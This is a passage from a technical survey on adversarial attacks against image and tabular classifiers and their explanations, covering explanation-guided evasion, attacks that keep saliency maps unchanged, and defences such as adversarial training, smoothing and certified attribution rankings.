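with the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries held fixed. Many studies change the search method or the network as well. In a comparison that Oksuz and colleagues consider cleaner, adding explanations raised the accuracy of the copied model by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. These gains are real but much less dramatic than a hundredfold saving in queries. The difference is partly one of measure, since it is hard to raise accuracy much on an easy task, however many queries the explanations save.

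These experiments measure copying, not evasion, and an attack that works on an accurate copy may still fail against the original. *XSub* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) describes a more direct black-box attack that uses explanations to choose which features to replace. The number of queries it needs does not grow with the size of the input.

An explanation's usefulness to an attacker also depends on its form. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies the copying of models for tabular data, notes that SHAP shows an attacker which features matter, while LIME can also suggest values to try. LIME divides numerical features into ranges, so an explanation might read "salary below €35,000". An attacker could naturally test the edge of that range next, although the decision may not change there.

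Some models explain approvals with the rules they used. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this by changing one feature at a time to a value just outside the rule. If the rule has too many features to test, the attacker can start with those that appeared most often in earlier explanations. More faithful explanations make these queries more useful, so a bank cannot protect its model by improving its explanations. It could withhold them, but an attacker with enough queries can compute LIME or SHAP explanations from the outputs alone.

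### Comparing the changes with the explanation

Studies usually report attack success as a single percentage, which does not identify the changes responsible. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) proposes checking each change against an explanation of the altered input. If the changes caused the wrong prediction, the explanation should show that the changed features now support that prediction.

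For a model with two classes, their measure is the share of changed features whose attributions support the wrong class. Suppose the loan applicant claims three pets but also reports one extra loan. The score rises from −0.7 to 0.1, and the bank approves the loan. Gradient times input is now (3.0, −1.2, 1.2), so the pets support the approval but the loans count against it, and the measure is 0.5. Amich and Eshete call agreement high if the measure is above 0.5, so this example does not qualify. With more than two classes, they calculate the share of changed features that support each wrong class and average these shares. They then average the result with the share that count against the correct class.

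The experiments tested eight models on three datasets. CuckooTrace records what 40,000 Windows programs do when they run, EMBER describes the contents of a million Windows programs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The attacks added features to malware or noise to the background of digits, without using knowledge of the model. LIME explained the malware predictions and SHAP explained the digit predictions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy in a follow-up test, in which the attacker used the explanation of the original input to choose what to change.

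| Dataset and model | Accuracy under attack | Examples with high agreement | Changes that support the correct class | Accuracy under guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 6% | 35% | 33% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 22% | 35% | 39% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 19% | 36% | 61% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 8% | 67% | 38% | 1% |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 16% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
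| EMBER, boosted trees | 56% | 95% | 7% | 27% |
| EMBER, neural network | 12% | 97% | 5% | 12% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 33% | 44% | 49% | 25% |

On average, 55% of the adversarial examples had high agreement, and 36% of the changes supported the correct class, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The 55% is presumably a share of only the inputs that fooled the model. Amich and Eshete's formula divides by all altered inputs, but that would make the 95% for boosted trees impossible, because that model still classified 56% of the altered inputs correctly.

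Amich and Eshete see the low agreement mainly as evidence that the attacks made many useless changes. This is plausible, because the changes were not chosen carefully, but it assumes that LIME and SHAP are faithful on the altered inputs, which the experiment did not test separately. The two forest models had the highest share of changes that seemed to work against the attack, and Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME's linear approximation may be inaccurate for such models. For the logistic regression, the model's own weights could be used to determine whether the explanations are correct, since they show exactly which way each change moves the score.

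The guided attack also casts doubt on the diagnosis. It changed only features that supported the correct class in the original LIME explanation, and average accuracy fell by a further 13.4 percentage points. High agreement rose to 81% on average. For the random forest, however, 51% of the changed features still seemed to support the correct class after the attack, even though accuracy had fallen to zero. Either the features interact in ways that reverse their effects, or LIME was wrong before or after the attack. A researcher who relies on the diagnosis needs to know which, although an attacker does not.

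### Looking for unusual explanations

If an evasion attack makes a network rely on unusual features, a defender might notice this in the explanation. *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues, 2017) describes an early detector that checks whether an input's explanation fits its predicted class. *ML-LOO* (2019) observes that adversarial examples near the decision boundary have sharply different attributions from the original images, and uses simple statistics to tell the two apart. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) computes SHAP values for units in the network's second-to-last layer rather than for pixels, and trains a detector on the patterns they form.

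A detector trained on examples of attacks may recognise only those kinds of attack. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports high accuracy for simple classifiers trained on SHAP values from 10,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet images, with a fifth kept for testing. All the altered images came from versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The perturbation budget was 0.1, which is more than six times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well the classifiers would detect smaller perturbations or other attacks.

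*PASA* (2024) avoids training on attacks and relies on explanation sensitivity. Its detector works in three steps.

1. Add noise to ordinary inputs, measure how much their predictions and attributions change, and set thresholds from the results.
2. Add noise to each new input and measure the same two changes.
3. Reject the input if either change fails to meet its threshold.

On average, the detector outperformed four others that also need no examples of attacks, by 14% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet. The attributions need not be faithful as long as they react to noise differently on altered inputs, which is what the experiments test. *PASA* also reports tests against attackers who try to keep both the prediction and the attribution within the thresholds. The detector remained competitive, and these attacks took more computation, which may deter some attackers but does not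 prevent an attack.

### Why an attack may seem to leave explanations unchanged

In December 2024, Nur and Sadat reported in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* that two common measures hardly change under evasion attacks. They attacked 189 ImageNet images with FGSM and BIM, which reduced a network's accuracy from 89.94% to 58.73% and 45.50% respectively. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of an image.

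One measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. The other was root mean square error (RMSE), the typical difference between pixels. Under BIM, the IoU fell from 34.66% to 32.75% for Grad-CAM and by less than half a percentage point for the other methods. The RMSE rose by about one point at most.

Nur and Sadat compared each explanation with the outline of the object in the picture, not with the explanation from before the attack, so these figures do not show that the explanations stayed the same. Suppose a dog covers four squares, the original explanation highlights the left two, and the explanation after the attack highlights the right two. Each explanation has an IoU of 50% with the dog, but their IoU with each other is zero. The averages also include images that the network still classified correctly after the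 attack, whose explanations were less likely to change.

Comparing the explanations directly gave a different result in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), where PGD attacks left an average IoU of only 0.21 between the original and new explanations for one method and 0.29 for another. These attacks aimed for randomly chosen classes, which probably changes explanations more than the untargeted attacks of Nur and Sadat. Still, a detector based on explanations could hardly work by measuring overlap with the object, and it would not have the original image for a direct comparison, so it has to learn what normal explanations look like.

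### Changing the prediction and keeping the explanation

An attacker who expects such a check can try to pass it. Zhang and colleagues' attack, called ADV², looks for an input x′ within the budget that minimises

L(x′, t) + λ · ‖g(x′) − m‖²

The loss L falls as the network becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen class t. The second term, weighted by λ, pulls the explanation towards a map m, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' attack. Here m is usually the explanation of the original image. The search runs ordinary PGD for a few hundred steps before adding the second term, because it is faster to find a misclassified image first and then repair its explanation.

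Zhang and colleagues had white-box access to the network and to four explanation methods: the gradient, CAM (which, like Grad-CAM, makes a map from a late layer), RTS (a second network trained to predict the map) and MASK (which searches for the parts of the image whose removal lowers the class's probability most). They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on each of two networks. The attack produced the chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The average IoU between the explanations of the attacked and original images was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. On images of skin lesions, the average IoU was above 0.62.

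An IoU of 0.5 means that two regions of equal size share two thirds of their area. A doctor who sees only the new map would have little reason to be suspicious, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this with people. The success rates cover only the predictions, so they do not measure how many explanations would have passed inspection. Even so, a normal explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right if an attacker could have prepared the input. An unusual explanation can still expose an attacker who did not expect the check.

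The attacker can also choose a completely different explanation. When the target map was a randomly placed rectangle or circle, the attack still produced the chosen class in at least 99% of cases, and the resulting maps were closer to the target than to the original. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each explanation method captures only part of what the network does, so the attacker can control that part and the prediction separately.

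Completeness limits this freedom only slightly for integrated gradients. If an attack raises the score by 0.99, the attributions must change by at least 0.99 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result. But an image in their experiments has about 50,000 pixels, so it would be enough to change each pixel's attribution by 0.00002, which is too little for a viewer to see.

In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out that a convincing explanation may make an attack more effective by persuading an expert to accept a wrong label. This matters more for a difficult scan, where a doctor might take a highlighted lesion as support for the wrong diagnosis, than for a picture of a dog labelled as a car, where anyone can see the mistake. Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that changes a model's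 correct output to match an expert's mistake.

Using several explanation methods would make the attack harder. Inputs built to preserve CAM's map changed it by an average of 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed MASK's map by 0.18. Ordinary PGD changed the two maps by 0.22 and 0.28. Attackers could respond by searching for inputs that preserve every method's map. They have already combined goals in this way against feature squeezing, a detector that simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes. Depending on the settings, it caught 75% to 99% of ordinary ADV² inputs, but only 3% to 52% of those also built to evade it, and the explanations stayed about as close to the originals as before.

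Zhang and colleagues also retrained RTS to make its maps change as much as possible under ADV². The retrained version gave nearly the same maps as before for ordinary images but visibly different ones for attacked images. An auditor who checked only the explanations would therefore find it less stable than the original.

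## Whether defences against evasion also make explanations stable

An evasion attack depends mainly on how steep the score is, whereas an attack on a gradient explanation depends on curvature. A defence can change one without the other. Take the score

S(x) = 1 + a · x₁ + ½h · x₂²

at the input (0, 0), where a is the slope and h is the second derivative. The gradient is (a, h · x₂). The cheapest evasion attack lowers x₁ by 1/a, while an explanation attacker moves x₂.

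| Model | a | h | Smallest evasion attack (L2) | Turn of the gradient when x₂ moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 11° |
| A quarter of the slope | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 39° |
| A quarter of the second derivative | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3° |
| A quarter of both | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 11° |

Reducing only the slope makes the model four times harder to evade but makes its explanation much less stable, because the curvature is h/a, where h is the second derivative and a is the slope. Reducing h and a by the same factor does not change the explanation's stability. So a defence against evasion makes the explanation more stable only if it reduces second derivatives by a larger factor than it reduces the slope.

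### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation is an evasion attack, usually PGD, on a training input x with the correct label y. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly, and the attacker lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the dual norm of the weights. In the three-feature model with w = (3, −1, 0.5), an L∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.55. Training can limit this damage only by making the weights smaller relative to the score, so it acts on slope. In a curved network, the attack also exploits the second derivatives of the loss, but their effect grows with ε², while the slope's effect grows with ε. When the budget is small, reducing curvature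 in the directions along a contour therefore lowers the training loss very little, and an explanation attacker uses those directions.

The linear case also suggests why adversarial training tends to give clearer saliency maps. Suppose a pixel averages +m in one class and −m in the other, and has a positive weight w. It adds w · m to the correct class's lead on average, but an L∞ attacker can subtract w · ε. If m is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract more than the pixel adds, so the pixel's best weight under attack is zero. Ordinary training keeps many of these slightly useful pixels, which look like noise on a saliency map. Adversarial training keeps the pixels where the classes differ strongly, such as those along an object's outline.

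Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a more formal account. They measure how closely a saliency map matches its image by the alignment

α(x) = |Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ| / ‖∇S‖₂

If a linear score has no constant term, the sum is just S(x), so the alignment equals |S(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the distance to the decision boundary. Among images of the same length, those hardest to attack must then be those that most resemble their saliency maps. With a nonzero constant, the alignment and the distance can differ. The three-feature model has a constant of −1, so at the input (1, 2, 2) its alignment is 2/3.2 = 0.625, twice the distance of 0.312 to the boundary.

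Deep networks weaken the link in two further ways. Each layer of a ReLU network usually has its own constants, which together add a remainder to the score. Also, a saliency map normally shows the gradient of the predicted class's score, whereas the distance to the boundary depends on the gap between that score and another class's. Etmann and colleagues prove that DeepFool's first estimate of this distance is at most the alignment plus one error term for each effect. If the error terms are large, an image can be far from the boundary even if its saliency map looks nothing like the image.

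They tested this on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. They penalised the squared length of the loss gradient, which restricts the slope directly, instead of using adversarial training. The more robust ImageNet networks had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, the alignment rose at first and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A clear map of one photograph therefore does not indicate that the photograph is hard to attack, even if robust networks produce clearer maps on average.

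Etmann and colleagues suspect that the penalty also made their ImageNet networks more linear, which would reduce second derivatives too. They did not test whether the maps were more stable. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because a black pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the sum even if the saliency map correctly shows that the absence of ink matters there.

### Clearer maps and stable maps

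*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared five ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same designs. The researchers tested nine attribution methods, partly by checking whether the highlighted area matched a box people had drawn around the object. Adversarial training significantly improved the match for the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. It made no significant difference for CAM and Grad-CAM, or for methods that hide or blur parts of the image.

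Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from the 76.15% it reached with ordinary training to 56.25%, but raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.35% to 36.11%. The larger DenseNet-161 lost less accuracy on unaltered images, dropping from 77.14% to 66.12%.

The robust networks scored better than the ordinary ones on the deletion measure but worse on the insertion measure. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which averaged 0.56 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one. Lower probabilities reduce the area under both curves, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Neither measure compares explanations fairly across networks with such different confidence.

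Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tested stability directly, which none of these measures does. They attacked the saliency maps of two small MNIST networks without changing the predicted digit. In the ordinary network, an average of 57.3% of the pixels ranked in the most important quarter stayed there after the attack. The average was only slightly higher, at 58.5%, in the network adversarially trained to resist evasion, although its maps looked much better.

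This is a single test on simple images, and the perturbation was fairly large. Its L2 length was 10 standard deviations of pixel brightness, or about a third of a standard deviation per pixel if spread evenly. A smaller perturbation might have shown a bigger difference. Still, the result fits the calculation at the start of this section, since a defence that mainly reduces slope won't necessarily steady the gradient's direction.

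### Training for stable explanations

A more direct approach is to add a penalty for unstable explanations to the training loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²

Here g is the saliency map and x̃ is an input that an explanation attack has found near x. The constant λ sets the weight given to stability. The penalty acts on second derivatives, because they determine how far the gradient moves between x and x̃.

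Levine and colleagues trained an MNIST network with softplus units in this way. Under the same attack as before, more than 80% of the top quarter stayed in place. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell only slightly, even when λ was very large. They did not report whether the network also resisted evasion.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine both aims in a method called EGAT. For each training image, it uses PGD to compute an adversarial example x′ and adds

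KL(F(x) ‖ F(x′)) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂

to the ordinary loss. The first term measures how far apart the two lists of class probabilities are, so it penalises a change in the prediction. The second penalises a change in the Grad-CAM map. EGAT therefore acts on both slope and curvature, at least where PGD leads it. But PGD looks for inputs that change the label, and an explanation attacker looks for inputs that keep it, so training may never visit the inputs where the explanation is least stable.

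EGAT also rewards maps that match a greyscale copy of the image, to save the expense of having people mark the important regions. A greyscale copy preserves the outlines of objects, but matching it also means marking bright pixels as important. For a black dog in snow, this would train the network to focus on the snow.

Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. The table averages their results. They attacked the models using ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. IGN is an earlier method that trains models to have stable integrated gradients, and DRE trains them to give explanations that stay consistent across different sets of training data.

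| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 13.1% |
| IGN | 85.3% | 19.7% |
| DRE | 85.3% | 23.8% |
| EGAT | 85.7% | 56.5% |

EGAT was less accurate than ordinary training on unaltered images in only three of the eight sets, by at most 1.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also report that it increased training time by 16%.

It is harder to say how much the explanation terms contributed, because PGD training might account for most of the gain and the main comparison has no network trained with PGD alone. The ten-step PGD attack used for testing is also modest, and adaptive evaluation often lowers the figures from such tests.

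EGAT's explanations improved by one measure and got worse by another. In five of the eight sets, hiding the highlighted region lowered the predicted probability more under EGAT than under any other method, which suggests that the region mattered. But in seven of the eight, showing the network only that region preserved less of the predicted probability than it did after ordinary training, so the region was often not enough for the prediction. Neither measure shows how the maps respond to an explanation attack.

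Training can instead use attacks that take the explanation into account. Noppel (2026) calls this explanation-aware adversarial training in a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*. The thesis extends existing forms of adversarial training to attacks on explanations and compares the extended forms with earlier ways of stabilising explanations. Noppel also studies whether protection carries over to other target explanations and attacker goals. This matters because a defender has to choose the training attack before knowing a real attacker's goal.

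### Smoothing only the explanation

Training a network again is expensive, and sometimes the person who explains a model cannot change it. SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and averages its gradient over N noisy copies of the input, usually 10 to 50:

aᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ ∂S(x + noiseₙ)/∂xᵢ

With many copies, this approaches the gradient of the average score around x. Averaging smooths the corners where the gradient would otherwise jump, which reduces the curvature of the function that the explanation describes.

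The earlier function, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.999 and 0 at x = 1.001. If SmoothGrad averages the gradients over enough copies of each input, using normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the results are 0.504 and 0.496, because about half the copies fall on each side of the corner.

Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect without noise. They replace the ReLUs with softplus curves, only in a copy of the network used to compute the explanation. With β = 10, the gradients at the same two points become 0.502 and 0.497. They prove that this method is equivalent to SmoothGrad for a network with a single unit, if the noise comes from a particular bell-shaped distribution. In deeper networks, they found only that the two methods' maps look alike. A β of about 1 worked well in practice.

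Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering the softplus parameter β restored the original explanations of images that an attacker had already manipulated, for all six explanation methods they tested. They also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, as an attacker who knows about the smoothing could. Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad still made the explanations substantially harder to manipulate, to a similar degree. Softplus needs only one gradient computation, while SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy of the image.

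Neither method defends against evasion. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions, with the same weights and decision boundary, so every adversarial example works as before.

The smoothed explanation also describes a different function from the deployed one. At x = 2 the toy function is flat, but softplus with β = 1 gives a gradient of 0.15. That value may be useful to someone interested in the wider neighbourhood of the input, but it is wrong as the slope at that point. More smoothing makes such differences larger, and a stable explanation can end up uninformative.

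### Guarantees for labels and for rankings

A defence that survives every known attack may fail against the next one. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if this label has a probability p above one half under the noise, it keeps its majority under every perturbation with an L2 length below

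σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. This covers every attack within that radius on that input, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It applies only to the majority vote, so the network has to classify noisy images well. In practice the defender estimates p from a sample, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence.

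The proof works because an average over noise cannot change quickly. A perturbation of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, so its slope is at most 1/σ. Levine and colleagues show that the same limit holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and apply it to the importance of each pixel. For a gradient explanation, limiting how fast the importances change limits the effect of curvature.

Suppose σ is 0.2, the perturbation budget is 0.03 and a pixel has an average importance of 0.8. The worst perturbation can lower this pixel's importance and raise another's at the same time, a combined shift of 2 × 0.03/0.2 = 0.3 standard deviations. An importance of 0.8 corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations. Subtracting the shift leaves 0.54, which corresponds to an importance of 0.71, so no pixel with an average importance below 0.71 can overtake this one.

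At least seven of the top ten pixels are guaranteed to stay in the top ten if the pixel ranked 13th cannot overtake the pixel ranked seventh. If fewer than seven stayed, at least four new pixels would enter, and at least one of them would have started at 14th or lower. That pixel would have to overtake one of the original top seven, which is impossible if even the 13th cannot overtake the seventh.

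The guarantee needs far more noisy copies of the image than SmoothGrad normally uses. With 50 copies of an ImageNet image, which has about 150,000 colour values, sampling error alone would require two importances to differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the sampling error in each importance to 0.031.

Even so, the guarantee ensured almost no overlap for existing methods. For the top fifth of the colour values and a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, the best guaranteed overlap was 0.00023, or about seven of roughly 30,000 values.

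As a remedy, they set the largest values in each noisy copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's importance is then the share of copies in which it reached the top group, like a share of votes for a label. If the top group is a tenth of the values and σ is 0.2, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that any value that reaches this group in at least half of the copies stays within the top 31% under every perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.03.

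This budget, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each colour value by only about 0.02 of a brightness level. The smallest perturbations that Ghorbani and colleagues used change each value by up to two levels, so they can be about a hundred times as large.

The explanations are probably more stable than the guarantee implies. In attacks on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations, a version of the new method was significantly more stable than SmoothGrad. But it was only about as stable as the squared variant with the same number of copies, whose guarantee on ImageNet was nearly useless. A guarantee can therefore be weak because the proof is weak, and not only because the explanation is unstable.

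### An explanation that has to reveal the attack

If an attack has changed the label, the explanation should change too, because an unchanged explanation would hide what the attacker did. *EnsembleSHAP* therefore guarantees that if an attacker changes the label by altering a few features, the explanation will list many of the altered features.

In the ensembles it explains, a base model votes on many random subsets of the features. A feature's importance is

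aᵢ = (1/d) · (share of the subsets containing feature i that vote for the predicted label)

where d is the number of features.

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, and the base model is given two at a time. An attacker alters C and D so that every pair containing either of them is labelled "cat", leaving only the pair A and B labelled "dog". The vote is five to one for "cat". Each patch appears in three pairs. All three are labelled "cat" for C and for D, but only two are for A and for B, so the explanation ranks C and D highest.

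An attacker cannot easily change the label without making the altered features more important, because only votes from subsets that contain an altered feature can change. The theorem in *EnsembleSHAP* gives the number of altered features that must appear among the highest-ranked ones, regardless of which features the attacker alters or how.

On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the explanation reports the top 5% of patches. If an attacker changes the label by altering up to five patches, the explanation is guaranteed to include, on average, at least 84% of the altered patches. The figure is 64% for CIFAR-10. Each patch can change by any amount, so the guarantee covers a visible sticker as well as faint noise. It does not cover small changes spread over the whole image, or attacks that change the explanation but keep the label.

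The base model in these tests received only 5% of the patches at a time, which probably reduced accuracy. The ensemble correctly classified 94% of unaltered ImageNette images but only 72% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on RobustBench.

### How far one defence serves both aims

In the MNIST test by Levine and colleagues, training against evasion barely made the explanations more stable. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that training for stable explanations is also an unreliable defence against evasion. IGN's higher average accuracy under PGD comes from two of the eight sets. On the other six, it was less accurate than ordinary training, and on one of these it scored 1.88% compared with 4.24% for ordinary training.

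An inequality that Chen and colleagues prove helps to explain this. If the slope is at most s at the starting point and the gradient changes at a rate of at most κ, a perturbation of length d changes the model's output by at most

s · d + ½κ · d²

With s = 2, κ = 4 and d = 0.1, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 0.02. Stabilising the gradient reduces κ, so it limits only the smaller term. Chen and colleagues use the inequality to argue that EGAT makes predictions provably more stable than adversarial training does. That follows only if EGAT reduces s or κ, which the proof assumes. The proof also takes the gradient as the explanation, while the experiments train with Grad-CAM.

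EGAT combines separate terms for resisting evasion and keeping explanations stable in a single training procedure, and its accuracy figures suggest that the two aims need not conflict. There is still no evidence that it would withstand an explanation attack.

Averaging connects defences and stable explanations more closely. A system could use the same noisy copies to vote on the label and to compute the ranking of Levine and colleagues, which would give both a guarantee. The ensembles in *EnsembleSHAP* already use one set of votes for both the label and the explanation. The label provably survives if the attacker alters few enough features, and if the label does change, the explanation is guaranteed to list many of the altered features. In both cases the defender has to average the explanation as well as the prediction, and needs a separate proof for each.

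## What an unstable explanation does and does not show

When an evasion attack succeeds, the model has made a mistake, because an altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. A successful explanation attack shows only that two explanations differ. One or both may be wrong, or both may be right because the model treats the two inputs so differently.

### Explanations have no true label

When two attribution methods disagree about a prediction, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms, such as completeness, a person prefers. Axioms also don't determine which explanation is correct after an explanation attack. For example, integrated gradients satisfy completeness on both the original image and the altered one, even if the two attribution maps have nothing in common.

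Narrower questions can often be answered. Although there is no way to look up how important salary was to the bank's refusal, anyone who can query the model can check whether a salary €1,000 higher would have led to approval. Auditors have several substitutes for a true label, most of which involve running the model again.

One substitute is infidelity, which compares the score changes that an attribution predicts with the actual score changes when the input is altered. The auditor's choice of alterations partly determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues show that it is the gradient for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and the Shapley value for a particular way of removing random sets of features.

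Researchers can also train a model so that they know which part of the input it relies on. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network learned to rely on the photograph. Another learned to rely on the caption because the researchers had randomised 60% of its photographs. Sixteen people then judged from explanations which half each network had used.

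| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only 32 answers, so the first three explanations differ by one answer each. People who saw those three did no better than guessing. The fourth had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues built it to predict the effect of removing either half of the picture, which is very close to what the participants had to judge.

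A further check replaces the network's last layer with random weights. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what that layer had learned. Yeh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.17 between a large image network's gradient explanations before and after the replacement. The correlation was 0.57 when they dropped the signs, as is usual in saliency maps. This check can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation that changes may still be wrong.

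### An accurate explanation can be unstable

If a model behaves differently at two nearby inputs, accurate descriptions of its behaviour there must differ too. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a continuous function of two features, a and b. The input space is divided into narrow strips, and the score depends only on a in one strip, only on b in the next, and so on. The two inputs in the table lie on either side of a border between strips.

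| Input (a, b) | Score | Gradient | Predicted effect of raising b by 4 | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 11.9) | 16 | (1, 0) | 0 | +2 |
| (20, 12.1) | 16.1 | (0, 1) | +4 | +2 |

Both gradients correctly predict the effect of tiny changes, so an explanation that gave the same slope at both inputs would be wrong for at least one of them. Both predict the effect of larger changes poorly. The average gradient over a wide area around either input is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the effect of raising b by 4. Whether the instability is a fault therefore depends on the size of the change the user is interested in.

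Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation's predictions vary much more between nearby inputs than the model's actual responses do, its infidelity must be high for at least one of those inputs. In the table, the actual effect is the same at both inputs but the predictions are 4 apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 2 or more. An auditor who finds an unstable explanation can check whether the model's response to larger changes is also unstable.

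Advice to applicants can also be unstable for good reasons. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose value of x lies between −1 and 1 and approves everyone else. An applicant at −0.01 can get approved with the smallest change by lowering x, and an applicant at 0.01 by raising it. If the advice changed gradually between the two, someone between them would be advised to leave x unchanged and would still be refused. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which vary continuously can fail as advice near a decision boundary.

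*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in the model. Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated in lending data, so two equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must then be wrong about one of the models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found that SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. However, the average describes the whole group of models, so it may not explain the decision of the one model that refused the applicant.

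### Does stability cost faithfulness?

An explanation that never changes has zero sensitivity but gives the user no information about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation trivial if it rules out no models beyond those the prediction already rules out. One of their examples reports the largest number in the input, whatever the model is. Another repeats the model's output, so it is perfectly faithful but equally useless. Neither low sensitivity nor faithfulness is therefore enough to show that an explanation is informative.

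These extremes suggest a trade-off, but Yeh and colleagues argue that there need not be one. They prove that SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the area it smooths. For infidelity they prove that

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · average infidelity before smoothing

C₁ is small if the model's responses vary little over the area compared with the explanation's errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if errors at different points cancel, as the errors of −2 and +2 do in the table above. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.6, the factor is 0.75, so smoothing removes at least a quarter of the average infidelity. Yeh and colleagues state this result for any C₁ up to 1/√2, but the factor is positive only if C₁ is below ¼, so the guarantee covers fewer cases than they suggest.

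On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As Yeh and colleagues smoothed over larger areas, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so the trade-off between the two appears only after a certain amount of smoothing.

Comparisons between methods are less consistent. Yeh and colleagues designed an explanation called Square, which has the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes square patches of the image. Among the explanations they tested this way, Square was both the most faithful and the most stable for digits. For ImageNet photographs, it was again the most faithful, with an infidelity of 0.04, but the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33. Integrated gradients with smoothing had an infidelity of 0.23 and a max-sensitivity of 0.48.

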